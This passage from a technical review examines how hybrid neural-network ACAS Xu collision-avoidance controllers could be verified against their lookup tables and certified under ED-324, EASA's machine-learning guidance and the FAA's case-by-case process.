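If the table defines correct behaviour, it should at least satisfy the properties that experts expected of its compressed version. Boniol and colleagues tested this with their decision diagrams. For each property, they built one diagram for the encounters it covers and another for the outcomes it requires, then combined these with the table's diagram to find covered encounters where the table gives a forbidden result. If there are none, the property holds at every grid point. Any they find are counterexamples that engineers can look up in the original table.

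The tables violate four of the ten properties, which are usually called P1 to P10 (P1 is not the 2021 team's Property 1).

| Property | Requirement | Networks (Katz and colleagues) | Tables that violate it, by previous advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, COC has a cost of at most 1,500 | Proved for 41 of 45, undecided for 4 | COC, strong left, strong right |
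| P2 | In the same encounters, COC never has the highest cost | Violated by 35 of 36, proved for 1 | COC, strong left, strong right |
| P5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is strong right | Proved for the one network tested (previous advisory COC) | Weak right, strong right |
| P7 | If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | Undecided for the one network tested (previous advisory COC) | Weak left, weak right |

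P8 applies only when the previous advisory is weak left, while the other nine properties apply to all five tables. Of the resulting 46 combinations of property and table, 10 fail. Boniol and colleagues confirmed that the counterexamples in all 10 were real violations in the original tables.

The networks and tables conflict less than Boniol and colleagues suggest when they write that several properties proved on networks don't hold for the tables. Nearly all the networks tested for P2 violated it too, and P7 was not proved in the original study. Katz and colleagues stated P5 and P7 only for encounters where the previous advisory was COC, and the table for COC satisfies both. The tables violate these two properties only when Boniol and colleagues extend them to other previous advisories.

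P1 is therefore the only property that holds for most of the networks but fails for the tables in the cases it was written for. Even that comparison has problems, because the networks copy an early prototype and the tables come from the later standard, and the designers may have changed the costs in between. P1 and P2 also concern costs, which the diagrams don't store, and the paper doesn't explain how they were encoded. The results for P1 and P2 are identical across all five tables, so the team may have replaced both with the same condition on the advisory.

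For P8, by contrast, the table was the right reference. P8 requires the system either to continue a weak left turn or to return COC in certain encounters with large vertical separation. Katz and colleagues found a network that violated P8 and traced the error to a disagreement with the table, which satisfies the property.

### Were the properties wrong, or the tables?

The properties may have been poorly chosen. Katz and colleagues judged the violations of P2 acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may advise another turn even when the intruder is far away. This would also explain why the tables violate P1 and P2 after strong turns, but not why they violate them after COC.

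The "distant" intruder in P1 and P2 may also be close in time, because the ownship flies at 1,145 feet per second or more and covers the minimum distance of 55,948 feet in 49 seconds or less. If the intruder is straight ahead, a system could reasonably give COC a high cost.

P5 also provides little evidence about safety. It applies when the intruder is 250 to 400 feet away, and the original version sets τ to zero, so avoidance has probably already failed.

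The violations of P7 are harder to dismiss. In the original study, P7 applies when the aircraft have 100 seconds before they lose vertical separation, which should leave plenty of time for a gentler manoeuvre than a strong turn. Boniol and colleagues must have kept a condition on τ, because without one P7 would cover the whole input space and forbid strong turns altogether. A tendency to repeat advisories can't explain these violations, since they occur after weak turns, not strong ones. However, the likely harm is an unnecessary manoeuvre, and none of the four properties shows that following the table leads to a collision.

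The other reading is that the table itself can be wrong. The best evidence comes from ACAS Xa, where Jeannin and colleagues found faults in an earlier table by comparing it with their safe regions.

The cases they found vary in seriousness. In the "do not climb" case that led the developers to improve the system, the model predicts that the intruder will pass less than a foot away horizontally and 67 feet away vertically. In another, the table gives COC even though an immediate descent would avoid a near mid-air collision, but the predicted vertical separation is 99.84 feet, just under the 100-foot limit.

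As European concepts for detecting and avoiding traffic mature, the ACAS Xu requirements will need to be assessed for suitability, according to the scope statement for the standard's first volume on GlobalSpec.

The two readings can both be right because they concern different properties. P2 and P5 look like poor tests, P1 is inconclusive, and P7 deserves an explanation from the table's designers. Boniol and colleagues do not settle whether the ground truth should be the table or a set of higher-level operational requirements.

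An assurance case can separate the claim that the hybrid controller behaves like the table from the claim that the table serves its purpose. The violated properties don't affect the first claim, and the 2021 case takes the second mainly from the standard. Picardi and colleagues ask for an explicit argument that the requirements for a learned component preserve the intent of the system's safety requirements. For ACAS Xu, each violated property would be a defeater in that argument, and the developers would have to show either that the behaviour is acceptable or that the table needs to change.

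A manufacturer couldn't simply correct the table, because the controller would then no longer match the standard. In the related standard for ACAS Xa, RTCA allows manufacturers to waive some requirements if they provide evidence of "equivalent system performance" and keep the system compatible with others. A similar rule for ACAS Xu could solve this problem by letting a manufacturer argue from collision rates instead of matching advisories, but the assurance case would then rely less on the box proofs and much more on the simulations.

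If the standards bodies themselves changed the table, the structure of the assurance case could stay the same, but most of its evidence would be out of date. The manufacturer would have to retrain the networks, verify every box again and build a new safety net.

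## What regulators and standards bodies have to work with

The arguments for certifying a hybrid ACAS Xu come from engineers and researchers, not from the authorities that would have to accept them. The assurance cases of 2021 and 2022 are proposals, as is DLR's 2026 comparison of its design with the objectives of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Christensen and colleagues do not report that any authority has approved or formally assessed such a controller, and neither do Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Authorities do have a draft standard, European guidance, a proposed European rule and an American procedure for judging individual projects.

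### Why the existing standards do not fit

DO-178C for software and ARP4754A for systems are written for products whose developers first specify what the product must do, then design it to meet those requirements. Reviewers can trace each requirement to the code that implements it. They also measure how much of the code the tests run, because untested code may do something the requirements don't include.

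Bezzecchi and colleagues at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace list five places where this fails for trained models. The last column applies their list to a network that copies the ACAS Xu table.

| Concern | Problem with a trained network | Network that copies the table |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The intended behaviour comes from examples, not written requirements | The table gives the required advisory at every grid point |
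| Traceability | Nobody can link a weight to a requirement | Same problem |
| Test coverage | A single test uses every neuron, so full coverage proves nothing | Engineers can count grid points instead of lines of code |
| Generalisation | The network may fail on inputs unlike its training data | No grid point is new to the network, but flight inputs fall between them |
| Deployment | The flight computer may run the network differently from the training computer | Same problem until engineers repeat the checks on the flight computer |

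The table largely solves the problem of requirements and eases two others. A manufacturer still needs an accepted way to present this evidence.

### The draft standard

The EUROCAE and SAE working group began in 2019 with a gap analysis. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* explains that the group first had to establish why existing standards can't be used reliably for AI. The group then started work on a standard, called ED-324 at EUROCAE and ARP6983 at SAE.

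The new standard, ED-324, sits between ARP4754A, which still governs the whole system, and DO-178C and DO-254, which still govern its software and hardware. The usual development process is drawn as a V, with design down one side and testing up the other, but ED-324 uses a W, made of two Vs. In the first V, developers prepare the data, train the model and verify it. In the second, they turn the trained model into flight software or hardware and verify it again. Pagetti contributed to the part of the standard on implementation.

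The draft applies to a "machine learning constituent", meaning one or more models and the data processing they need to run. In a hybrid controller, this would probably include the networks and the code that scales or rounds their inputs. The check module and safety net could remain ordinary software.

The standard was still unpublished in late October 2026. In SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), slides presented to the FAA in August 2025, the group was aiming for June 2026. A first SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and a EUROCAE consultation had just opened. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gave a later target, the third quarter of 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the group's web page, later listed ED-324 as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

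#### A network that copies a known function

The 2025 slides have no separate category for a model that copies a known function. The first issue covers models that learn offline from examples with known answers and don't change in service. An ACAS Xu network fits that description, so the general process would apply to it.

That process doesn't fully suit hybrid ACAS Xu. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the draft, developers divide their data into training, validation and test sets. Both hybrid teams deliberately used the whole table for all three, and an applicant would have to explain this to a reviewer who expects separate data. A worked example in an official document would help. The group had planned to publish a report on use cases in the second quarter of 2026, but EUROCAE now gives a target of June 2027.

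The group has also considered formal proofs. An episode of EUROCAE's video series *AI in Aviation* (2025) covers their use under ED-324. This matters more for the 2021 design, which depends on solvers, than for DLR's.

### The limit at level C

The most serious obstacle is that the first issue of ED-324 covers systems only up to development assurance level C, the third strictest of five, no matter how well the network matches the table. Developers must still assess how severe a failure would be, and they can't use the standard if that severity calls for level A or B. EASA has set the same limit for the first applications it will accept, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues.

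ACAS Xa needs assurance level B. If ACAS Xu gets the same classification, a hybrid falls outside both the draft standard and EASA's initial policy, even with a perfect proof. Christensen and colleagues write that a wrong ACAS X advisory could have catastrophic results, which would normally require level A. Having no one on board the drone doesn't by itself justify a lower level, because the other aircraft may be carrying passengers.

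The safety net probably does not justify a lower assurance level for the network. Engineers can sometimes relax the level of one component if an independent one catches its errors, but the safety net never checks the advisories that the network issues. EASA also refuses to lower the level of a learned component merely because it is part of a larger system.

A manufacturer might instead argue that a network tested at every possible input is just a compact way of storing data, and that DO-178C is enough. The working group's slides give this some support by describing a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect. An authority would still have to accept the argument, which would be easier to make for DLR's design, where the network only ever receives grid points, than for the 2021 design.

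The decision diagrams that Boniol and colleagues built have no learned components, so the limit on machine learning doesn't apply to them. For a system that handles one intruder at a known position, that may be a bigger advantage than their size.

### What EASA asks for and what a hybrid supplies

EASA's main guidance is a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02, March 2024). It is not a regulation, and EASA applies it to individual projects through special conditions.

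The guidance is built around learning assurance, the activities that show developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. Objectives whose codes start with LM concern the trained model, and those whose codes start with IMP concern the inference model, the version that runs on the aircraft. Christensen and colleagues match their design to eleven objectives and single out three of them.

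| Objective | What EASA asks for | What DLR's hybrid supplies | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM-04 | A numerical bound on how well the model generalises | An exact comparison at every grid point | Inputs between grid points |
| LM-10 | Verification of the trained model against its requirements | The same comparison, with the table as the requirement | The network alone fails at some points |
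| IMP-11 | Verification of the inference model once integrated | The same comparison for the assembled controller | A repeat on flight hardware |

#### LM-04 and the zero generalisation gap

The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's error rate on the examples used to build it and its error rate on the inputs it meets later. Statistical learning theory can put a limit on it. In the simplest version, if the examples are a random sample of future inputs, then

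gap ≤ √( ln(2M/δ) / 2n )

where n is the number of examples, M is the number of different models that training could have produced, and δ is the chance that the bound is wrong.

Such bounds are nearly useless for networks. An HCAS network has 21,105 parameters of 32 bits each, so M can be as large as 2 to the power of 675,360. With 53,792 examples and a δ of 5%, the bound on the gap is 2.09, or 209 percentage points, while two error rates can differ by at most 100 points. Lowering the bound to one percentage point would take about 2.3 billion examples. More refined bounds exist, but according to EASA's own notes on LM-04, they are often too loose for large networks.

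DLR's exhaustive sweep replaces the estimate with an exact count over the whole grid, so the gap is zero even though the networks make errors. The corrections stored in the backup table then remove those errors. The zero gap and the removal of errors come from different parts of the design, though Christensen and colleagues treat them as one result. Without the backup table, the sweep would still give a gap of zero, but the aircraft would receive wrong advisories.

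The paper explicitly limits its claim to the grid. HCAS has grid values for τ at 40 and 60 seconds and none in between, so it treats an intruder 51 seconds away as if it were 60 seconds away. If the reference system interpolates between those values instead, the sweep doesn't measure the resulting difference.

Whether the evidence is sufficient therefore depends largely on how the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the learned part has to work, is defined. EASA wants evidence for the whole domain. The DLR team defines it as the set of grid points, and its evidence covers all of them. An authority could reasonably object that aircraft fly through a continuous range of distances and angles. The applicant would then need a separate argument that rounding does no harm, and Christensen and colleagues leave coverage of the space between grid points to future work. The 2021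 box proofs cover that space, but only for Property 1, which is a weaker requirement.

#### LM-10 and IMP-11

Both objectives call for requirements-based verification, which means testing whether the product meets its requirements. If the table is the requirement, the sweep is as thorough as such a test can be on the grid.

LM-10 concerns the trained model, however, and only the controller as a whole meets the requirement. EASA might accept that the corrections make up for the network's failure to meet it, or it might ask for a separate requirement that the network can meet alone, such as a minimum agreement rate. IMP-11 fits better because it concerns the model after integration, when the backup table is in place.

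The hardware matters for IMP-11 because EASA expects developers to show that moving a model from the training computer to the aircraft doesn't degrade it. If the platform later changes, they must work out which evidence to produce again. The DLR team ran its sweep on a workstation, which wouldn't satisfy the objective for a real installation. Repeating the sweep with onboard hardware is feasible. The slowest board that Boniol and colleagues tried averaged 514 microseconds per network evaluation, so it would take about 64 hours to cover all 449 million points of the real ACAS Xu tables.

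#### Robustness and tools

LM-13 calls for evidence that the model is robust in adverse conditions, including when inputs fall outside its domain. Christensen and colleagues propose a range check to detect such inputs and leave the response to the surrounding system. The HCAS domain includes only one speed, so a strict check would reject almost every real encounter and leave the surrounding system to handle it. A full-scale version would need a much larger domain for the check to reject few encounters.

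The sweep does make one objective, LM-03, easier to meet. Under LM-03, developers who rely on their training software as evidence must qualify it, which means showing that it can be trusted. A hybrid's developers don't have to rely on training software, because they check the finished network without assuming anything about how it was trained. But they do rely on the program that performs the check, so they must qualify that program instead.

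### Proposed Issue 03

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. EASA still listed it as proposed in September. The draft widens the guidance from machine learning to AI in general, including reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, and renumbers the objectives.

LM-10 becomes SU-LM-11 with almost the same wording. Two objectives, SU-IMP-06 and SU-IMP-07, cover what IMP-11 covered. LM-04 changes the most, because EASA splits it in two:

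- S-LM-06 asks for a bound before testing, based on theory.
- SU-LM-14 asks developers to verify generalisation after training.

Christensen and colleagues call the split advantageous because the sweep satisfies the second objective on the grid, but they acknowledge that statistical bounds are still too loose to satisfy the first for large networks. Unless EASA accepts the exact count in place of a theoretical bound, the hybrid would meet only the second objective. Under Issue 02, an applicant could offer the sweep alone as the answer to LM-04. The new version may therefore be slightly harder for a hybrid to satisfy, although it would be odd for EASA to insist on a theoretical bound when the exact count is available.

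Issue 03 also adds Level 3, or advanced automation, where the human may be remote or absent. This could matter a great deal for ACAS Xu, because a drone that turns by itself would belong to Level 3 if nobody can step in during the encounter, and Issue 02 has no guidance for that case. The drone would belong to Level 2 if a person supervises it, and a system that advises a pilot fits Level 1. The DLR team assumes that the encounter takes place in European Class C airspace, that every aircraft broadcasts its position, and that a pilot first judges whether an advisory is safe to follow.

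### From guidance to European rules

EASA has also started to write binding requirements. On 10 November 2025, it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems (EASA, 2026).

Comments on EASA's proposal closed in March 2026, and the agency had not published its responses by September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). The proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them, so it leaves out a drone that avoids traffic entirely on its own. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to individual areas of aviation.

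According to EUROCAE, the notice refers to the draft of ED-324. The working group wants authorities to recognise the finished standard as a means of compliance, which would let a manufacturer follow it instead of negotiating every point. EASA's recognition isn't automatic. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA wants the standard to cover both aircraft and air traffic management, keep its end-to-end technical scope and reflect practice across the industry. EASA was also worried that the standard would arrive too late for its rulemaking, and the standard's target date has since slipped.

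#### MLEAP

EASA has supported research into how applicants could meet its objectives. The EU-funded Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP) ran for two years and published its final report in May 2024. The partners, Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis, studied generalisation, data completeness and robustness.

ACAS Xu was one of their examples. According to Christensen and colleagues, MLEAP worked out an operational design domain for ACAS Xu and HCAS from the networks' inputs, such as range, bearing and relative heading. Other researchers had included weather, time of day and the pilot's reaction time. The DLR team adopted MLEAP's approach because the ACAS X standards already specify ranges for those inputs.

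That choice makes an exhaustive check possible because it avoids having to list every kind of weather, which nobody could do. Everything else, such as the effect of rain on a sensor, has to be covered in the safety case for the rest of the system. EASA's MLEAP research programme considered ACAS Xu a useful test case, but it did not assess a hybrid controller for approval.

### The FAA's case-by-case route

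The FAA started later than EASA and works in the opposite order. EASA writes general guidance first, while the FAA learns from individual applications and expects broader standards to follow. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles instead of detailed rules. As Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, the FAA will

- use existing certification methods unless they are clearly inadequate,
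- begin with models that stay fixed after training,
- start with less critical functions and expand as experience grows, and
- treat experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights as places to gain that experience.

ACAS Xu networks fit two of these principles because they are fixed and would fly on drones. They conflict with the principle favoring less critical functions, because collision avoidance is not one.

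The FAA also has reservations about ED-324, because it thinks the draft focuses too much on how developers build a model and not enough on the finished product. In meetings with industry, it has listed properties that applicants should measure, including the model's precision, its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data covers the valid inputs.

Most of these can be checked directly for a hybrid. On the grid, its precision and expected error can be counted exactly, and the data includes every valid input. Sensitivity is harder, because at a border between advisories a tiny change in bearing can turn a weak left into a strong left. The table does this too, so a faithful copy must as well. The FAA's approach therefore seems to suit the hybrid better than a standard focused on process, although the FAA has not commented on the design.

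The most relevant FAA agreement concerns a different network, part of a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The small neural network replaces an algorithm that needed too much computation. Collins gave the FAA descriptions of the network, its operational design domain, and its training data and process, along with test results. Collins and the FAA agreed on what evidence would show compliance, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, a document that settles how one project can meet the regulations.

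This resembles the ACAS Xu problem, since a compact network replaces a calculation that engineers already trust. But the altitude function is at level D, and a pilot who gets a poor recommendation can ignore it. Under the agreement, the network also had to meet the usual assurance requirements. The agreement shows that the FAA will accept evidence for a trained network at a level where an error does little harm.

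The FAA has since looked at more critical functions, at least in research such as its 2026 study of a level A runway alignment system. An issue paper may be the quickest way to get a hybrid ACAS Xu formally assessed, because a manufacturer can ask for one before ED-324 is published. The first question would probably be which assurance level the controller needs.
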